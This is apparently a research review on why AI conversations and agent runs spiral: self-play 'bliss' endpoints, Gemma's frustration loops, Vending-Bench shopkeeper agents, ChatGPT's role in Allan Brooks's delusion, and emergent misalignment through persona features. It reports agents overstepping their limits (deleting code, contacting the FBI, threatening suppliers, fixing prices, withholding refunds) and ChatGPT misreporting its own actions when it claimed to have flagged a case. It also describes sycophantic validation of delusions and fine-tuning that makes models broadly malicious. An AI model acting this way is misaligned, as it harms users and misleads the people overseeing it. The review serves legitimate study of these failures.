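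The two cards also define bliss differently. The Opus 4 card includes emoji exchanges and silence in the bliss state. The Mythos Preview card treats them as separate endings and uses "bliss" only for capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The 32% for Opus 4.1 therefore excludes some conversations that the Opus 4 card would have counted. The 13% from the audits comes from a third procedure, with assigned tasks and up to 50 turns.

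Changing the test procedure can even reverse the result. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, compared conversations between two copies of a model with monologues by a single copy. Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in 5% of the conversations but 98% of the monologues. The monologue rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures suggest that the tendency persisted for some time after it disappeared from Anthropic's test, then weakened in monologues too. It still appeared in other scenarios, although one of them gave the model a menu of topics, which is a much stronger hint than an open instruction.

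There is less information about the newest models. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (both 2026) have no separate section on self-play, though Korpman writes that Anthropic repeated the test up to Fable 5.1.

### Debates within and between models

Other companies' models also have typical endpoints. Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on topics from zoos to the death penalty, and each model ended in its own region, whether or not the copies had opposing roles. Their separation score is above one for all eight models, but it would be above one even if the regions shared a centre.

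A more useful check is whether a model's debates on different topics grew more alike. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average from the replies and compared how widely they were scattered at the first and last turns. The scatter shrank to 60% of its original size for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63% for GPT-4o mini and 87% for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, including both Claude models. Each of these five models' debates moved into a region typical of that model while becoming less like each other, so "endpoint" here means a broad region.

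The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each one moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. A score of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Every partner moved further towards Haiku's endpoint than Haiku moved towards the partner's.

Chance alone produces some apparent pull toward the partner. If a model's self-play debate on one topic happened to end far from the model's average, a second debate will probably end closer to that average, which is typically also closer to the partner. This bias should be largest for models whose debates vary most. But Haiku, whose endpoints were widely scattered, had the lowest score, while Gemini, whose endpoints were the most compact, scored 0.54. The bias therefore doesn't easily explain the differences between models.

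On average, paired models ended 24% closer together than their self-play endpoints were. The most compliant pair, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended about 1% further apart. Some of the average convergence must come from the set-up, because paired models were answering each other in one conversation, whereas their self-play endpoints came from two separate conversations that may have covered different parts of the topic.

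The content of the replies supports the idea that models influence each other unequally. A judge model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each reply commented on the conversation itself. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33, and the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Models paired with Haiku began to make such comments more often. In Anthropic's test of open-ended conversations, the conversation itself was also the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's runs. The two procedures differ in almost everything except the model, so their agreement is good evidence that the tendency comes from Haiku.

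### Are these endpoints attractors?

No self-play study has run all three tests for an attractor. Wang and colleagues came closer with their paraphrasing experiments, in which the paraphrases settled into two-step cycles.

| Experiment | Different starts, same end | Return after a disturbance | Staying there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 in self-play | Yes, in most open-ended chats and 13% of audits | Not reported | Longer runs fade towards silence |
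| Ko and Geiping's debates | Partly: regions are typical of each model but broad | Not tested | Not tested beyond the last turn |
| Repeated paraphrasing | The alternation is shared, the texts are not | The cycle survives edits to 5% of the text | Yes, for 15 rounds |

Pairing different models doesn't show whether a model would return to its own region after a disturbance, because the partner stays until the end. Researchers could test this with a small change to the experiment. They could replace one copy with another model for a few turns, put the original back, and compare the ending with those of undisturbed runs.

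Opus 4 also complicates the third test. According to Bowman and Fish, very long conversations go from manic joy to calm and then to many nearly empty turns, with perhaps a single candle emoji. If so, the joyful stage is temporary, and the later near-silence is the better candidate for an attractor.

### Why models give typical answers

One proposed reason for the narrow range of endpoints is mode collapse, which makes a model give the same few answers in separate chats. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured it on open-ended requests that have many good answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, using fairly random sampling. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

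The researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. These figures overstate the models' lack of variety, because two people answering the same question would also write related texts. The river metaphors are clearer evidence, because nothing in the request called for a river.

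*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers during post-training. Because readers tend to prefer familiar text, raters tend to choose the more typical of two equally good answers. Training then turns this small preference into a much larger difference in probability.

The calculation starts from what training tries to maximise. Let p be the probability of an answer in the pretrained model, q its probability after post-training, and r its reward. Training usually maximises the average of

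r − β log(q/p)

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and β sets its strength. At the optimum, this expression has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the average. Solving for q gives

q ∝ p × exp(r/β)

Now suppose that the reward is the true quality u plus a bonus for typical text, α log p. Substituting this gives

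q ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(u/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so post-training raises each pretrained probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. If α equals β, the power is 2. Three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If α is five times β, the power is 6, and the first answer gets 95% of the probability.

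Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1 is the same arithmetic as lowering the temperature, with a power of 2 corresponding to a temperature of 0.5. But training applies this to whole answers and builds the result into the weights, so the effect remains when a user samples at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters favoured answers to which a base model assigned higher probability. The estimated strength of the preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no preference for typical text. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't establish how much of the narrowing comes from raters. Other parts of training could also favour typical answers, such as fine-tuning, which often shows the model only one answer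 to each request.

The paper is named after its remedy, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. The model could therefore still produce less typical answers, but it rarely did so in response to an ordinary request.

### From narrow answers to narrow endpoints

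There is direct evidence that models repeat themselves across samples, that raters prefer typical text, and that some self-play conversations end alike. The first two findings may explain the third, since a model that gives few different answers may also end its conversations in few places. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies changed how narrow a model's answers were and then measured where its conversations ended.

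A simple example shows why the link isn't automatic. Suppose a conversation is always about either science or consciousness. On each turn, a conversation about science has a 30% chance of moving to consciousness, and one about consciousness has a 20% chance of moving back. Sharpening the model by squaring the probabilities of moving and staying, then rescaling them to sum to 1, makes both moves less likely.

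| | Original model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from science to consciousness | 30% | 16% |
| Chance of moving back | 20% | 6% |
| On consciousness after 5 turns, starting from science | 58% | 51% |
| On consciousness after 10 turns, starting from science | 60% | 66% |
| On consciousness in the long run | 60% | 73% |

The sharpened model ends up more concentrated on one topic, as the conjecture predicts. But it also changes topic less often, so the starting topic matters for longer, and fewer of its conversations have reached the common endpoint after five turns. The same sharpening can therefore look like weaker convergence in a short experiment and stronger convergence in a long one.

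Ko and Geiping's results don't fit the simplest version of the conjecture either. If narrow answers made all of a model's conversations converge, its debates should have become less scattered, but they became more scattered in five of the eight models. The conjecture would have to explain why conversations on different topics can spread out while staying in a region typical of the model.

Ko and Geiping's finding that models end in different regions is compatible with *Artificial Hivemind*, even though different models gave similar answers in that paper. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average reply for each topic before comparing models, which removes what the models have in common and leaves their differences. Two models could both use the river metaphor and still differ in how much they flatter each other about it.

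### A small bias that grows

Scott Alexander's June 2025 post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the best-known explanation of spiritual bliss. It compares self-play to an experiment in which ChatGPT copied an image, then copied the copy, hundreds of times. Whatever the starting photograph, it ended as a caricature of a black person. Alexander suggests that the model had a bias towards adding diversity that was too small to notice in one image but accumulated because each copy started from the last. In the same way, a slight inclination to talk about consciousness and bliss would accumulate as two copies of Claude respond to each other.

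If every reply is 5% more spiritual than the one before, the total increase is about 40% after seven replies and more than elevenfold after 50. This would explain why Claude can answer a question about flatworm genetics without saying anything spiritual, yet still end up on spiritual themes in conversations with itself. It also fits the conversations that Claude could end, which stopped after about seven turns and rarely reached the spiritual stage.

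The same accumulation can happen without a second speaker, because a model's own earlier text stays in its context and can push the next passage further in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.5 turned spiritual in almost all of Korpman's monologues. Anthropic saw a related pattern when a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi". The model's replies expressed puzzlement for about seven turns, then began a story or a series of fun facts that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two. A human user can also take the second model's place, as in the spirals that some chatbot users have experienced.

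But feedback doesn't amplify every tendency. When Ko and Geiping had models debate without assigned roles, the models settled at different levels of support for the positions they debated, rather than growing more extreme as the conversation went on. Anyone who attributes these repeated endings to accumulating bias has to explain why models' opinions about tuition fees level off while their interest in consciousness keeps growing.

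### Where the bias comes from

Feedback can explain why a small tendency becomes large, but it doesn't determine which tendency grows. Most accounts attribute that to Claude's trained character. Alexander argues that a model trained to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious will imitate the kind of person who has those traits, including that person's other habits. In his words, "Claude is kind of a hippie." The philosopher Robert Long also connects the state with Claude's character. Bowman thinks that fine-tuning taught the models to make conversations warmer and more curious, and that 50 rounds of this lead to "mantras and spiral emojis".

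Anthropic's comparison of model generations supports this explanation. The procedure gave each model the same opportunity for feedback, but the main topics and endings changed between generations, so the cause of these differences must lie in the models. That cause could be something other than character training, because successive Claude models also differ in their pretraining data and methods. Bowman calls the differences between them "so far from being controlled experiments" that they reveal little about where the behaviour comes from.

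Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, wasn't surprised that two copies of Claude drove each other to an extreme, but he hadn't expected the same extreme nearly every time. Claude is also curious about science and fond of jokes, and the character account doesn't explain why these tendencies didn't dominate a good share of conversations. Fish suggests that the spiritual tendency may be only slightly stronger than the others. If one tendency grows by 6% a turn and another by 5%, the first is only about 60% ahead after 50 turns. For compounding to produce complete dominance, the growth rates would have to differ by more than that, or the tendencies would have to compete, with each reply about consciousness making a reply about science less likely.

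Many models may fall easily into mystical language. Llama and Gemma also produced mystical prose when steered far from the Assistant persona, although neither was talking to itself. Claude's character might therefore determine how readily a conversation leaves ordinary talk, while patterns common to many models shape how the text sounds afterwards, but no experiment has tested this.

Anthropic also showed Opus 4 its own transcripts and asked it to interpret them. Opus 4 described the conversations as positive and joyous and said they should continue. This is weak evidence that a preference for the state draws conversations towards it, because the same training that makes Claude speak warmly to its copy would also make it speak warmly about the transcripts.

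### Running out of things to say

Another possible explanation is that two copies with no task, no new information and no way to leave run out of things to discuss. Anthropic observed that its models sometimes invented a small project at the start, but this faded within a few turns. They then either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into loops. Bowman describes the same sequence for any subject, with the copies reaching a natural stopping point, expressing gratitude for the discussion, and carrying on into bliss.

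The conversations that Claude could end are the best evidence for this. They turned to consciousness and then gratitude, as usual, and then finished. Mythos Preview's conversations most often ended up in an endless discussion of how to conclude, as one would expect from a model that has said goodbye and keeps receiving replies.

A lack of new input can't be the whole explanation. The auditing model kept giving Opus 4 new messages, often about an assigned task, and about 13% of those runs still reached the bliss state. The lack of input also doesn't determine where a loop settles. In Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, the model received nothing new either, but each sentence kept most of its meaning because the task was to preserve it. Ko and Geiping cite related work by Tacheny (2026), who found that the instruction strongly influenced whether a loop narrowed or kept exploring.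 An open-ended instruction doesn't keep a conversation on its subject, so the model's own tendencies have more influence.

### Why the mania winds down

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected to the feedback account. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, and added that it also fails earlier in the conversation. If feedback were reinforcing the talk about consciousness, the copies should go deeper into philosophy, but they abandon it for gratitude and bliss.

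A defender of the feedback account could argue that more than one quantity grows or shrinks at a time. If each message is 10% shorter than the last, a 200-word message shrinks to about eight words after 30 turns, leaving room for little more than an emoji to express any remaining emotion. Self-reinforcement would add to the effect, since a context full of very short messages makes another one likely. But the defender would be choosing which quantities to amplify after seeing the result. To turn the argument into a prediction, researchers would have to measure the trends in length and tone during the first few turns and use them to forecast the rest.

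Conversations can wind down without going through a manic stage first. The later models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never reached the bliss ending, yet 57% and 66% of their conversations shrank to single emoji. Winding down therefore probably has a separate and more general cause, such as repeated goodbyes between speakers who can't leave. The bliss that came before it in Opus 4 would then depend on that model's character and on feedback, which would also explain why new training could remove the bliss while conversations still wound down.

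## Why do some conversations and agent runs spiral?

Two copies of a model talking to each other can drift into an extreme state without anyone steering them there. Other spirals begin with a user who keeps rejecting the model's answers, a task that goes wrong, or a person with a false belief that the chatbot elaborates. The model's own replies then make the spiral worse.

### Gemini and Gemma after repeated failure

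Between June and early August 2025, users complained that Gemini had begun insulting itself while attempting tasks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In a June case described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more, then deleted the code files it had created. In another session, it repeatedly failed to fix a coding problem and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". According to PC Gamer, it then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

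Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August. Windows Central reports that Google had made some updates and was working on a permanent fix. Kilpatrick's description fits the 86 repeats, which look like an ordinary repetition loop. The list before them was already close to a loop, since every item reused the same phrase. But looping doesn't explain why the model repeated self-reproach in particular.

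In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether repeated rejection reliably produces such language. They gave nine models a task and rejected every answer. Some tasks were ordinary questions, while others were impossible number puzzles, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150. The prompt for this puzzle falsely said that a solution existed. Conversations lasted three to eight turns, and the researchers collected 4,000 replies per model. A judge model scored the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high frustration. These scores measure the model's wording and don't establish that it feels anything.

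Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had the highest frustration scores. In the longest conversations, its average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of those conversations showed high frustration. Some replies broke down into capital letters and crying emoji. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became very self-critical but remained coherent. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of the longest conversations showed high frustration.

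Soligo and colleagues then changed what Gemma could read in the puzzle conversations.

| What the model read | Replies with high frustration |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | About 80% by turn 5 |
| The rejections, with its own earlier replies hidden | About 14% by turn 5 |
| The full history, quoted inside one user message | 77% by turn 8 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of each rejection | Almost none |

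Rejection starts the spiral, and the model's own replies greatly amplify it. This is causal evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show which part of the replies matters, because hiding them removed both the failed attempts and the distressed language. Replacing the replies with calm paraphrases of the same failed attempts would separate the two.

The tendency seems to come largely from post-training. In one test, base and post-trained models continued replies from the first 20 tokens, before any emotional language appeared. Post-trained Gemma continued with high frustration in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for its base model. The post-trained Qwen and OLMo models never did. Google hasn't published enough about Gemma's training to show which part of it is responsible.

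Soligo and colleagues almost removed the problem by training Gemma further with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles cut Gemma's rate of high frustration across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering its scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Training on calm replies alone didn't help, perhaps because it never directly penalised the frustrated ones.

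The training made the model much less likely to start spiralling, but the model was still poor at recovering. When the researchers had it continue an extremely distressed reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same as for the base model. None of the models they tested recovered consistently.

### Answer thrashing

A model can get into a similar state without a hostile user. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning swings between two answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card by Claudius Papirus, describes the model as computing one answer but being compelled to give another. Anthropic found that internal features associated with panic, frustration and anxiety were active during these episodes.

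One possible explanation is that the model's reasoning supports one answer, but its learned probabilities strongly favour the other when it writes the answer. The model would then try to correct each wrong answer and write the same wrong answer again. The active features don't show whether anything like distress drives these swings, because those features could equally be a response to text full of contradictions.

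### Simulated shopkeepers that never recover

A single misunderstanding can start a spiral in an agent run. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A second agent handled physical jobs such as filling the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the model could read only the last 30,000 at any time. It had tools for taking notes.

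Results varied widely between the five runs of each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end, compared with $844 for one human who played once. But it made a profit in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a worst result of $369.

Many failures began when a model read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed that the goods had arrived that morning, although they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, which produced an error because there was nothing to load. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models often began searching for someone to fix it.

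In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant the business had failed. It announced a closure, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The software kept sending reminders to continue the mission. Sonnet replied that the business was dead, then that it was physically impossible, and eventually sent an empty message. It had no way to end the run, just as the copies of Claude that kept receiving replies after saying goodbye had no way to end their conversations.

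Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and then wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money. In its emails, it first threatened legal action in 30 days and eventually gave the supplier a one-second deadline. By then it was complaining of 77 days of fees. Its 30,000-token memory typically filled in 32 days, so the original mistake had probably dropped out of the context, but Haiku had kept repeating the accusation in its emails.

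Recovery was rare but possible. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, and it later asked repeatedly for something else to do. More than 800 messages after giving up, it reread a delivery email and found that the date in it was later than its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full memory caused the failures by comparing the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took far longer to fill than the others'. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence against the memory explanation than it seems. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, since a model that lets more simulated time pass between messages would reach both days later.

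The size and direction of the gaps are better evidence that a full memory doesn't generally trigger the breakdown. On average, Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled, and Sonnet stopped 51 days after. Keeping more text could still make things worse. GPT-4o mini did worse when its memory was larger, and in Kaplanski's experiment injected text had a more lasting effect when the loop kept its full history.

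### Later models in the shop

The test's harder successor lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the average final balance over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later competition between three models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs, which developed both tests, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard version.

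The problems reported in these newer runs are mostly misconduct, such as fixing prices and withholding promised refunds. This suggests the models have become better at staying on task, but average balances can't confirm it. Four runs that each end with $10,000 and one that collapses to nothing have the same average as five runs that each end with $8,000.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three, began the conversation on 6 May 2025, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory and that the safety of the internet depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness. The conversation took about 300 hours and contained more than a million words.

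Brooks was curious and put in most of the time, but he also had doubts. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him the discovery was real, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how ChatGPT treated supposed signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to warn the US National Security Agency.

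Asking the same chatbot for a reality check was a weak test because its context was full of its own earlier assurances. According to Longreads' (2025) summary of the article, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, says that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that their replies have become absurd.

The spiral ended with help from outside the conversation. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt his claims when nobody responded to him. He then took them to Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. It is unclear whether Gemini gave this answer because it was a different model or because it didn't have the million words of the earlier conversation in its context. A new ChatGPT conversation with an empty context might have given the same answer.

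When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that his delusion had no basis in reality. But even after the delusion ended, it kept making up things that Brooks, who was distressed, wanted to hear. It said it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, then claimed that it had flagged the case manually. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither.

### What 19 harmed users' transcripts contain

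*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. The researchers defined 28 codes for features of a message, covering sycophancy, affection, self-harm and violence, delusional content, and mental health. A language model applied the codes to each message, using the three preceding messages as context. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time. Johnson and Huo later reanalysed the same transcripts.

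Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of user messages. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2%. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy, over 70% and over 80%.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 10%. They discouraged violence after about 17% of the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, and encouraged it after 33%, although one passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement.

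Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to bring up romance.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from the same 19 people to estimate how much each side influenced the other. In the paper's statistical model, every delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. The half-life is the number of turns by the influenced speaker that it takes for the effect to halve.

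| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's strength of 5.68 would multiply the odds of a delusional reply by nearly 300, but the reported averages imply that the effect has already faded for one turn when the chatbot replies. The remaining strength is about 1.25, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. The chatbot's influence on itself starts slightly lower but lasts much longer. The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, so new effects were added before the old ones had faded. On average, their own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional one.

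Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to trigger sharp increases in delusion and chatbots then sustain them. Their statistical model fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the view that chatbots merely echo the user's beliefs.

These estimates may exaggerate self-influence. The statistical model includes a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so stable differences between conversations could look like influence, as with Johnson and Huo's odds ratios. The labelling could also inflate the estimates, because the annotating model read the three previous messages before judging each new one. The experiment that hid Gemma's replies is firmer evidence that a model's own text can sustain a spiral, although it concerned frustration rather than delusion.

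None of this shows how common delusional spirals are. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded transcripts without signs of delusion. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 19 volunteers could easily have come forward whether spirals affected one user in 100,000 (8,000 people) or one in 1,000 (800,000 people).

The sample also has no comparison group, so it can't show that chatbots were more sycophantic with these users than with everyone else. Companies have the data to answer both questions, but Adler, quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, warns that companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good.

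### How spirals begin and end

| Spiral | What feeds back | Onset | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma under rejection | Rejections and the model's own replies | Average frustration rises over several turns | The test stopped; recovery from severe distress was unreliable |
| Vending-Bench agents | A mistaken belief, restated in the model's own messages | One misread event, then escalation | Usually the end of the run; once, a reread email |
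| Delusional conversations | Messages from both sides, especially the chatbot's own | Several weeks in Brooks's case | For Brooks, other people's silence and a second chatbot |

The vending failures most resemble a flip followed by a spiral. The model misreads a delivery in a single step and keeps the mistaken belief, but its reaction can take hundreds of messages to become extreme. Gemma's average rises more smoothly, though an average can hide sudden jumps. Mehta and colleagues describe some conversations in the Stanford transcripts that seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief, so the delusion may not have begun at any single message.

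## Do flips share a mechanism with misalignment?

A chatbot's hostile outburst can look like a sign of bad intentions that its polite replies had concealed, but it could also come from the same feedback that produces harmless loops. The difference matters for safety because clearing the context would remove a problem caused by feedback but not a lasting tendency in the weights.

Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against the intentions of the developer and the user. Even a repetition loop fits this definition, so it is more useful to compare flips with two narrower kinds of misalignment. A model has a bad character if it gives harmful or malicious replies on many subjects. It is strategically deceptive if it behaves well in some situations so it can pursue a different goal in others.

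Flips and misalignment could share a mechanism in four senses:

- The same feedback: text already in the context makes more of the same behaviour likely.
- The same circuits: the same attention heads or neurons produce both.
- The same representation of character: both move the hidden states in the same directions, such as one that separates cruel characters from kind ones.
- The same goals: both serve an aim that the model pursues across situations.

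Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model can keep repeating a random string or keep producing insults because earlier ones are in its context, but only the insults have anything to do with character.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best evidence about how models represent bad character comes from training experiments. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same result after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank,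 starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and a judge model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
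| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The secure-code column is the fairer comparison. Qwen3's score fell by 32 points after training on insecure code and by 11 after training on secure code, so the insecure answers account for about 21 points of the drop.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that use role-play.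 Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

Boosting the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature can also change before the behaviour does. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity rose, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which was between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds account, in which a shift can have no visible effect until the model is near the crossover.

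The change was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. This quick recovery suggests that the harmful training had mostly changed which character the model adopts.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Becoming misaligned therefore partly resembles leaving the Assistant persona in terms of the model's internal features. Boosting a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the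 time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

If boosting a feature produces bad behaviour, that doesn't prove that a misaligned model relies on it. Only about 20% of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose for steering caused misalignment. Suppressing some of the strongest, in Qwen and Gemma 2, didn't consistently restore good behaviour in misaligned models. Suppressing another Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% after all three kinds of harmful training, which is better evidence that the misaligned models relied on it.

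### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler method in 2025 that uses persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and a judge model discards replies that don't follow the prompt. As with the steering vectors of Bigelow and colleagues, the persona vector is the average hidden state of the first set of replies minus that of the second, and adding it to the model's hidden states strengthens the trait.

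In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from versions of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout its training. They obtained working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, yet vectors from early in pretraining could steer the finished chat model. Post-training therefore reduces how often a model acts on these traits without removing the directions that represent them.

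Other evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment builds on what is already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states from before the harmful training to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

If these directions remain in the finished model, a persona break could activate them without any new training. Lu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they found a correlation between distance from the Assistant persona and harmful answers on the next turn. But they measured a general Assistant Axis, not the toxic persona feature or an evil vector. A direct test would track those two directions as a conversation drifts, then suppress them to see whether the harmful replies stop.

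### Misbehaviour from examples in the context

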